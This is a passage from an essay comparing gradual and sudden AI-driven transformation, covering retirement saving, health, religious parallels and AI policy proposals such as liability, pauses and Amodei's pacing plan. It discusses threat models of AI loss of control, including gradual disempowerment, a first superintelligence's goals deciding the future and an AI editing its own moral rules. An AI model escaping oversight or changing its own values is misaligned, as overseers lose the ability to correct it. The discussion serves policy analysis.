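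Both men's forecasts were easily late enough to justify saving for retirement. Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045, and More's best guess was around the middle of the century. If More, who was 38 at the time, had planned to retire at 65, his savings would have had to last 16 years to reach Kurzweil's date and about 21 to reach his own, so their disagreement should hardly have changed his plans.

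The calculation treats every dollar as equally useful, so it always recommends saving either everything or nothing. In reality, the first dollars in retirement pay for food and rent, and later ones pay for luxuries. Suppose instead that a life has two equal periods, work and retirement, that savings are the only income in retirement, and that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Someone who saves a share s of their income then has an expected satisfaction of

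ln(1 − s) + p · ln(s),

plus a constant that depends on the rate of return. This is highest when s = p/(1 + p). The rate of return has no effect on the answer, because a higher return makes each saved dollar worth more but also means that fewer dollars are enough.

| Chance that money still matters | Best share to save if every dollar counts equally | Best share with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
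| 100 percent | Everything | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | Everything | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | Nothing | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | Nothing | 5 percent |

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy soon give similar advice. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests multiplying one's normal retirement savings by the chance that this transformation won't have happened by retirement, then saving somewhat more. In the model above, likewise, a 50 percent chance calls for two-thirds of normal saving instead of half. In the LessWrong discussion *Rational retirement plans*, one commenter argues that short timelines may justify saving less, but probably not saving nothing, because reaching old age with nothing is so bad.

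Rapid growth might make savings more valuable instead of pointless. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI will one day replace all human labour, so that wages go to whoever controls the AI. In the baseline case, each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to its wealth on the day the AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth before then. Their efforts largely cancel out because only relative wealth counts, but the competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it.

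In the model, productivity grows by 30 percent a year after the AI arrives, so an investment that kept pace would grow about 14-fold in ten years. These results depend on the assumption that wealth decides who controls AI. If every household received an equal share, the extra reason to save would disappear.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) similarly expect full automation to make wealth ever more unequal. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so the need for labour has limited how much capital can earn. Full automation would remove this limit. Patel thinks the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up owning almost everything.

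Elon Musk expects abundance to reach everyone. According to Fortune (2026), he told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, though he also warned that a high universal income might come with social unrest. In a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Allison Schrager replied that people would need savings if AI disappointed, because markets could fall for years while governments collected less tax and struggled to pay for benefits. Saving would have been pointless if AI killed everyone, but she did not think that possibility should decide anyone's retirement plans.

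Schrager has the better argument. Savings work partly as insurance, so they are most valuable in futures where their owner would otherwise be poor. Following Musk's advice could leave someone without a comfortable old age if he is wrong, which is a worse loss than the few holidays a saver gives up if he is right.

Expectations can also affect how accessible people want their savings to be. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not putting money into his 401(k), an American retirement account that usually penalises early withdrawals. He wanted to be financially prepared for an AI-enabled war or another disaster, and he might not be able to withdraw the money in time.

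There is little evidence about how most people respond to such expectations. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* uses surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the following year. Economists would normally expect worried people to save more, but some of these workers may already have been short of money. Fearing for one's job is also very different from believing that money will soon be pointless.

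### Staying alive for each stage

If More is right that people will become posthuman in stages, starting with much longer lives, they only have to survive until the first effective treatment for ageing. That treatment may then keep them alive until a better one arrives.

A calculation shows how the expected date changes the value of good health. Suppose that a 50-year-old has a 0.4 percent chance of dying within a year, that this risk doubles every eight years (roughly as it does in rich countries), and that good habits halve it at every age.

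| Years until a treatment for ageing | Chance of living to see it | Chance with good habits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 percent | 98.8 percent |
| 20 | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| 40 | 24 percent | 49 percent |

For someone who expects the treatment within five years, good habits hardly change the odds of living to receive it, but over a forty-year wait they double those odds. A moderately good treatment after twenty years would help even more, because a 50-year-old would have to reach only 70, not 90, to benefit from it.

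A believer in the Singularity can also plan in stages. In their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage*, Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges" to a very long life. People would use the best current medicine and habits to stay alive until biotechnology could slow ageing, then use biotechnology to stay alive until nanotechnology could repair the body. Kurzweil expected faster progress than More did, but his advice about health was much the same.

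The order of the stages is uncertain, since AI has so far advanced faster than medicine. Even if superintelligence came first, More's brakes would still apply. Someone would have to test and produce the treatments, so people would still have a reason to stay healthy. Good habits would become almost irrelevant only if the Singularity were very sudden, and relying on that would mean taking a large risk to avoid a minor inconvenience.

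Chislenko thought people should prepare psychologically as well. He observed that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement, and called this "death forward". He advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. That is probably easier if change comes in stages, because people can see after each one whether they still value the life they have.

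### Waiting for rescue

More had noticed what he called a distressing number of people who advocated very long lives but apparently did not exercise or eat well. They were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called people "Passive Singularitarians" if they saw the Singularity as a form of salvation that others would bring about, so that they need take no responsibility for the future themselves. This was his impression of people he knew, and he gave no count.

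Max More did not think the idea of the Singularity had to make people passive. But he thought the danger was greater when people gave the event a definite date, and greater still when they considered it inevitable. He worried that Vinge's talk of throwing away all the old rules, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". In the Rapture that many evangelical Christians expect, God suddenly takes the saved away to a better place. The only benefit More could see in a passive faith in the Singularity was that it might replace even less reasonable beliefs.

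Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology could still go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity. But he did not think the longing for salvation was necessarily irrational. He suggested that people may have this longing so that they can anticipate the Singularity, and that irrational belief systems may have hijacked the Singularity rather than the reverse.

More replied that this seemed to require someone to have given people the longing for a purpose, and he saw no evidence that anyone had designed them. He thought the longing might be a side effect of the desire to understand and solve problems. He said people who can't solve a problem want to believe in a higher power that can, such as a tax accountant, a car mechanic, the government or a god. In his view, the longing becomes irrational only when people take unfounded stories literally.

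Kurzweil's position contains a tension, because he also said that stopping technological progress was essentially impossible. If so, a passive person might ask why they should help. One possible answer is that even if the Singularity is certain to arrive, it may not go well. Another, which More gave, is that local delays matter a great deal to the people who live through them. His example was a patient who dies of nerve degeneration because religious conservatives have held up stem cell research. Such a delay can be fatal to a patient even if it barely affects a worldwide average.

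Expecting a Surge can also make people passive. Someone who trusts the brakes to prevent any sudden change may see no need to prepare for one, and someone who expects steady progress may leave the work to others, as a Passive Singularitarian does. More warns against treating any future as guaranteed.

### Comparisons with religion

In the 1998 discussion, Brin placed the Singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". People had long hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the cheap nuclear power promised in the 1950s and the space colonies proposed in the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for contemporary society.

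Vinge suspected that he had entered the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some psychological need. He added that people who deny having such biases are deceiving themselves.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, compares transhumanism with millennialism, the belief that a transformed and far better world is coming soon. He draws mostly on texts, from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and St Paul's promise that the dead will rise with imperishable bodies to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who thought reason might conquer disease. He finds that many Singularitarians, like many religious millennialists, expect the transformation to come whatever people do.

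Hughes also cites a 2007 survey in which more than nine in ten members of the World Transhumanist Association who responded said they expected progress to come from human effort, not divine intervention. He adds that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. The parallel is therefore closer for some believers in the Singularity than for the movement as a whole.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robotics and AI: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a wish for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people will receive purified bodies to live there. In the AI version, people escape their bodies by moving their minds into machines. Geraci goes further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, arguing that Jewish and Christian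 beliefs about the apocalypse caused this way of thinking. A handful of books can show a resemblance, but they are weaker evidence of a cause, and they don't show whether readers stopped saving money or exercising.

The comparison can help people prepare. Hughes's earlier essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argues that millennialist habits of thought lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them. It recommends learning to recognise these habits so that people can separate them from well-founded estimates of risk.

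However, resemblance to a religion does not make a forecast false. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and about fire destroying the world long before anyone built a hydrogen bomb. Whether computers will soon surpass people depends on evidence about computers, not on why people find the idea attractive. Vinge noticed that Yudkowsky presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, a combination that has helped many ideologies spread whether or not they were true. But he added that the combination is sometimes true.

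The resemblance does make other people's belief in the Singularity weaker evidence that it is coming. If many people would believe in it whether or not it were coming, we can infer little about its chances from the number of believers. Brin, for example, wrote that he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". An awful alternative gives people a reason to work for a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely.

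*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) presents warnings about AI alongside a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who calculate dates from scripture, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts based on other evidence. The list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

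### Belief in progress

A Surge looks less like the Rapture than a Singularity does, because nobody is suddenly saved. But it resembles the belief that history is a story of improvement, which critics have also traced to religion. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, doesn't discuss the Surge by name, but he counts More among the transhumanists who take progress for granted, because "perpetual progress" is one of More's Extropian principles.

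Verdoux argues from history that transhumanists tend to count the problems technology has solved and leave out those it has caused. Early supporters of the petrol car, for example, argued that it would reduce pollution by getting horse manure off the streets. If engineers one day build defences against nanomachines that could devour the living world, people may celebrate this as progress, although they would be only about as safe as they were before nanomachines existed.

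Verdoux also objects to the starting point of many comparisons. Kurzweil contrasts modern life with the short, poor and disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux cites anthropologist Mark Cohen, who argued that European city dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. Cohen's evidence from skeletons and modern hunter-gatherers suggests that health declined after people took up farming, and Verdoux says it did not clearly recover until the twentieth century. This is strong evidence against steady improvement but weaker evidence about the future, because the recent gains in health came when science and technology advanced fastest.

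Verdoux's remaining argument is that technology has made extinction more likely. He notes that Bostrom listed 23 categories of risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, whereas only one or two existed before 1945. But anyone can increase such a count by dividing the categories more finely. He also sees a rising trend in experts' estimates, including a 30 percent chance of extinction within 500 years, at least 25 percent within a century and 50 percent by 2100. Different people made these estimates at about the same time, so they show disagreement more than a trend. Spread evenly, the 500-year estimate is only about 7 percent a century.

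Even the most pessimistic of these figures would not justify spending everything. A 50 percent chance of extinction over a hundred years is about 0.7 percent a year, far below the 4.8 percent at which saving stops being worthwhile in the simple calculation. This risk matters much more for what people do together, including what they ask of governments, than for their pensions.

"Surge" describes how fast life changes, so a Surge does not have to be an improvement. But More assumes that the next stage will be worth reaching when he advises people to stay alive for it. If each stage brought greater dangers as well as longer lives, good personal habits would still protect people from heart disease, but not from an engineered plague.

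Verdoux nevertheless supports transhumanism, in a form he calls "rational capitulationism". He expects it to increase the risk of extinction, but by less than the alternatives would. Bans could drive dangerous research underground, and a return to hunting and gathering would cause enormous suffering, since the Earth could not feed its present population that way. He therefore favours drugs and implants that improve thinking, so that people can better manage the dangers they have created. This could work only if enhanced people are wiser as well as cleverer, because the same drugs would also help someone design a weapon.

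## What public policies follow from each expectation?

If superhuman AI transformed the world within months, governments would need safeguards in place before the first such system existed, because they would not have time to see what it did and then write rules. That system's goals would matter more than almost any later law. If the transformation took decades, governments could observe what went wrong, correct it and spread the benefits, much as they did with cars and electricity.

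Lawmaking is slow even when it goes well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force 40 months later. At that speed, legislators could complete nine rounds of lawmaking during a thirty-year transformation but not even one during a six-month transformation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

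According to More, slow institutions are one of the things that should make change gradual. But the same institutions also have to respond to the change. They delay uses of AI that need their approval, such as new medicines, more than they delay laboratories that don't need it. Slow government can therefore delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers.

### The Proactionary Principle

More's own policy is the Proactionary Principle, a rule for decisions about technology that protects the freedom to innovate and weighs the harms of restricting a technology as well as the risks of allowing it. He wrote its first version after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, as an alternative to the precautionary principle. A well-known form of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, calls for protective measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even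 if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also requires the activity's proponents to prove that it is safe.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, More (2013) argues that applying the precautionary principle literally would have blocked almost every important advance, including aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. He adds that restrictions can also do harm, so the principle would require precautions against its own use. Econlib (2007) traces his argument to the economic idea of opportunity cost, in which progress that people never see because it was prevented is as much a loss as visible damage.

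More's criticism is strongest against strict versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. More quotes this wording in the July version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) but still considers every form of the precautionary principle biased against progress. Yet judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting its costs, so the Rio version is closer to More's position than he acknowledges.

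His principle grew from seven parts in the first version to ten in 2005 (the July text introduces its ten as nine). By 2013 he had reduced them to five, which he called "Pro-Actions":

1. **Be objective and comprehensive.** Use tested methods of forecasting, consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by giving up a technology.
2. **Prioritise natural and human risks.** Treat both kinds alike. Put known threats before hypothetical ones, immediate threats before remote ones, and irreversible harm before passing harm.
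3. **Embrace diverse input.** Consult everyone whom a decision may affect, and let people make their own trade-offs where possible. Warnings are usually better than bans.
4. **Make response and restitution proportionate.** Consider restrictions only when harm is both reasonably likely and severe, keep them narrow, and make those who cause harm pay for it.
5. **Revisit and revise.** Record the original forecasts, compare them with what happened, and change the decision if necessary.

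Whoever wants to restrict a technology carries the burden of proof throughout.

More planned a book on the principle and told the Extropians' list in November 2005 that he was halfway through writing it (More, 2005). He called it forthcoming in *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* and promised that its sixth chapter would compare the Surge with the Singularity. The book seems never to have appeared. *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, is a different work. More's 2025 series of newsletter essays is the closest thing to the missing chapter.

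The comparison would have been useful because More's principle works much better in a Surge. People can revisit a decision only if they survive the first mistake and have time to act on what they learned. More's priorities also conflict when the danger is superintelligence. He ranks hypothetical risks low and irreversible harms high, but he gives no rule for ranking a hypothetical risk of irreversible harm.

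He also writes that greater uncertainty and instability make major policy changes harder to justify. That is sensible advice when a government might disrupt a working economy. In a Singularity, however, uncertainty would be greatest just as the chance to act was disappearing, so governments following this advice would tend to do nothing until it was too late.

Max More accepts that AI, self-replicating nanomachines or engineered viruses might cause extinction, and argues that people should respond by developing defences even faster. This works if defenders can keep up with attackers, which is more plausible when change takes decades.

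He worries at least as much about delay. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate with Yudkowsky and others in which More stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. His reason was that everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AGI might help to stop.

About 60 million people die each year, perhaps two-thirds of them from diseases of ageing. If AGI would end ageing, each year of delay would mean about 40 million avoidable deaths, or 0.5 percent of the people now alive. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the extra year would not change that chance should side with More.

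### Many decisions or one plan

More's preference for an Emergent Surge over a Forced Surge, the centrally planned kind, is clear from the Proactionary Principle. He wants people to make their own trade-offs, and he fears that vague rules give officials power they can use unfairly or that industries can capture. He did not state this preference in 2009, but Prisco wrote in a comment that he hoped the Surge would be emergent.

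A government that ran a crash programme to build superintelligence would be trying to force a Surge. The freedom to innovate is not an argument for such a programme, which would put a great deal of power in a few hands. Some cases are mixed. In 2020 the American government bought hundreds of millions of doses of Covid vaccine before the trials had ended, but competing companies developed the vaccines in their own ways.

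More proposes liability instead of advance approval. Under common law, people pay for the injuries they cause, and the more foreseeable the risk was, the greater their liability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took a similar position in September 2026, favoring product liability over an approval system to discipline AI companies. The EU's new strict liability rules are due to take effect on 9 December 2026.

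Liability works well for ordinary accidents, because courts can measure the damage and the company can pay. It works badly for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed what the company is worth, and nobody could sue if everyone were dead. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

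### Relinquishment and Friendly AI

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a much stricter policy in a 2000 article for *Wired*, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and even to limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as his model. He feared technologies in these fields more than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and small groups might build them without rare materials or large factories.

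The biological weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent for relinquishment. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy knew that relinquishment would need inspections, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Under a sudden Singularity, it would also have to be almost universal, since a single laboratory could undo it. Under a Surge, one violation would do less damage, but relinquishment would deprive the world of decades of medical and economic progress.

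Yudkowsky had a similar fear but drew the opposite conclusion. He expected a self-improving AI to keep the goals it started with, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve the original ones. He therefore thought someone had to work out good goals before anyone built such an AI. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together.

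Friendly AI needed hardly any legislation. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a plan requiring everyone's cooperation will fail, and that a plan one group can carry out is more practical. This view follows naturally from expecting a very fast takeoff, in which the first system determines everyone's future. Such a plan also leaves a small group to choose goals for everyone.

He later lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing illegal data centres. He still expected a sudden break, but his policy was now closer to Joy's than to his own earlier one. The policies people favour therefore depend both on how fast they expect change to be and on whether they think they can make the first superintelligence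 safe.

### Democratic control and a social wage

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Hughes (2007) agreed that human-level AI was likely and dangerous but doubted that a few programmers could solve the problem alone. He said an AI might edit its own moral rules, and its mind might be too alien for people to understand. He compared this to his gecko, which he had kept for ten years without ever feeling that they had communicated, though he estimated that they shared 60 percent of their DNA. He also thought that superintelligent people, as well as machines, would need to be friendly.

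Hughes wanted public institutions to share the task. He called for international monitoring of dangerous software, citing the Storm Worm, a virus that had by then infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to study it. He proposed licensing minds that want to use dangerous abilities, much as drivers are licensed. Only accountable governments would control the most dangerous systems, as they control nuclear weapons. But he thought the monitors would probably need powerful AI themselves and, like soldiers with elephants in battle, might control it badly.

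He also expected machines to take over most jobs by the middle of the century. His remedy was a "social wage" that would give everyone, including people who own no machines, a share of what the machines produce.

A social wage becomes much easier to pay for if the economy grows. Suppose workers receive half of national income and automation cuts their share to a tenth. If total income stayed the same, the government would have to tax all other income at 44 percent to replace what workers had lost. If total income doubled, a 17 percent tax would be enough. In a Surge, governments would have years to raise the tax as jobs disappeared. In a Singularity, governments might lose the ability to tax the machines' owners before making the first payment.

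In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the British futurist David Wood defines the Singularity as an "unprecedented radical discontinuity" that AIs far more intelligent than people will set off. Yet his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles* contains many rules that suit gradual change. Under these rules, developers should submit their plans to outside review, avoid systems that nobody can understand, and keep people in charge of the systems they build. If they can't meet these conditions, they should stop.

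In an August 2025 blog post (dw2, 2025), Wood writes that his priority has changed from governing AGI as it arrives to pausing work on any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. He thinks AI only modestly better than today's could still bring great abundance. He put the chance of a pause at about two-thirds, while one reader put it at 1 percent. Wood's main reason for hope is that the superpowers changed course on nuclear weapons in the 1980s after scientists had described nuclear winter. They reduced their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads, so the precedent is stronger evidence that a race can be slowed than that it can be ended.

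### Is slower safer?

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because people could then learn and adapt. With more time, researchers could test each system before building a stronger one, and a mistake with a weak system would usually do less harm. Workers could retrain, and voters could remove a government that handled the change badly. These are good reasons to prefer a Surge, but a slow transition also has dangers.

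*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden break or an AI plotting against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill these roles better and more cheaply, companies and states have less reason to care what people want.

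Each step may look sensible. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that takes most of its revenue from AI companies listens more to them than to its citizens. Those companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which often give their citizens less say because they need less tax revenue from them.

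People might notice the change and vote against it, especially early on, while their work and taxes still gave them bargaining power. But a slow loss has no clear moment for resistance, and any country that resisted alone would fall behind. A social wage would solve only part of the problem, since people could be comfortable and still depend entirely on whoever paid them. Wood similarly argues that people have to secure their share before a few owners control the most powerful AI, because afterwards they will have no leverage.

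A slow transition could also let one developer pull far ahead. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking argues that advanced AI could give one group a decisive advantage over everyone else, which the host compares to having guns against swords. But slower growth makes a short lead less dangerous. A developer six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' if AI's abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month.

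Small differences in growth can compound over a long transition. If one company grows by 50 percent a year and an equally large rival grows by 30 percent, the first will be about 17 times as large as the second after twenty years. It can use its profits to buy competitors and lobby governments. A Surge gives competition authorities time to act, but they must recognise the danger before the company becomes too powerful to restrain.

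If governments stop AI research while spare computing power builds up, the delay can make a later jump in AI capability larger, as Vinge's forecast implied. Whether slowing down is safer therefore depends on what slows down and how people use the time.

### What preparing for a jump can cost

Policies designed for a sudden Singularity often concentrate power. Stopping every dangerous project requires knowing who owns the world's advanced chips and how they use them. Allowing only one approved project would make enforcement easier, but its managers might then control the first superintelligence. The surveillance and the monopoly would probably remain even if the Singularity never came.

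More (2006) raised two objections to global regulation of nanotechnology, and both also apply to AI. Terrorists would not submit their weapons to a regulator for approval, and a worldwide agency might impose the strictest country's rules on everyone. The first objection is weaker for AI systems that need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

Gregory Stock argues in another chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* that a ban on genetic enhancement would deprive people of its benefits, and that enforcing the ban would do further harm. He thinks the loss of benefits might be small because research would move to other countries, but finding out who had broken the law could require genetic tests of babies. A pause in AI would cause similar harms, and a global pause would require inspections that many governments would resist.

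Enforcement would also get harder with time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller data centres unless the pause also stopped research into more efficient training methods, and such research is much harder to detect.

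Preparing for a jump may still be justified despite these drawbacks, because a small chance of extinction can justify a great deal of inconvenience. But the drawbacks are a reason to prefer measures that governments can reverse, and to be wary of giving one organisation permanent control.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

None of the recent proposals uses More's terms, so the comparison with his two futures is an interpretation and not their authors' own.

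MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which would be slower than a Singularity but faster than a Surge. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once the two are about equal, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

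They illustrate the problem by imagining the last hundred years sped up tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and the first atomic bomb would fall three months after the Manhattan Project began. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on giving a superintelligence the right goals, though many people who expect one think it could then solve all other problems. Some problems, such as new weapons, may come before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and others can be solved only in advance. For example, countries might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

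Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions, and starting work on laws for digital minds and resources in space. They also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to their own use of AI. This would deliberately release one of More's brakes so that governments could respond faster.

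Others want to slow AI development itself. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI's abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

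Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their frontier models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test those models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
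- The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The waiting period is the measure most clearly aimed at a sudden Singularity, because it slows the feedback in which AI builds better AI. Its effect is probably modest. In the model of Li, Gao and colleagues, a three-month delay keeps growth finite but still extremely fast, so a 90-day wait would not slow it to a Surge.

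Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and a real rule would cover fewer improvements.

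Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed some training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that this six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Keeping that waiting period throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

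Lifland supports most of Amodei's measures but thinks they are far too weak. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If China refused, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. The two disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. Amodei's plan may work if a few months are enough, but ten years of research would require an international agreement.

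In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

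Sacks goes further and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that fear of AI is becoming a panic. The charge of regulatory capture fits the plan's audits and risk reports, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, better than it fits the waiting period. A waiting period mainly hurts the leader, because it holds back the most capable models while rivals catch up.

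Amodei is no longer the only head of an AI company asking for strict limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for them on the same day. Their agreement makes new rules more likely, but the companies would also help write them, which worries Karpf.

### Measures for both futures

Governments don't know which future is coming, so the best measures are those that help in either. Most people who proposed the measures below did not judge them by this standard, so the verdicts here are inferences from their arguments.

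| Measure | In a sudden Singularity | In a Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Research on giving AI safe goals | Helps greatly, if it succeeds in time | Helps |
| Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Helps, if it starts beforehand | Helps |
| Early agreements to share power and benefits | Helps, if they bind whoever controls the first system | Helps |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Helps a little | Makes little difference, at a small cost |
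| Social wage | Probably comes too late | Helps with income, but not with loss of influence |
| Liability and rules that governments revise as they learn | Makes little difference, because there may be no second chance | Helps |
| Burden of proof on those who want restrictions | Harms, because proof may come too late | Helps with most technologies, less with slow losses of control |
| Long international pause | Helps, if countries can enforce it and use the time well | Harms, by delaying medicine and growth |
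| Permanent relinquishment | Helps only if it is almost universal | Harms |
| One central project to build the first superintelligence | Could help or harm, depending on its goals and who controls it | Harms, by concentrating power |
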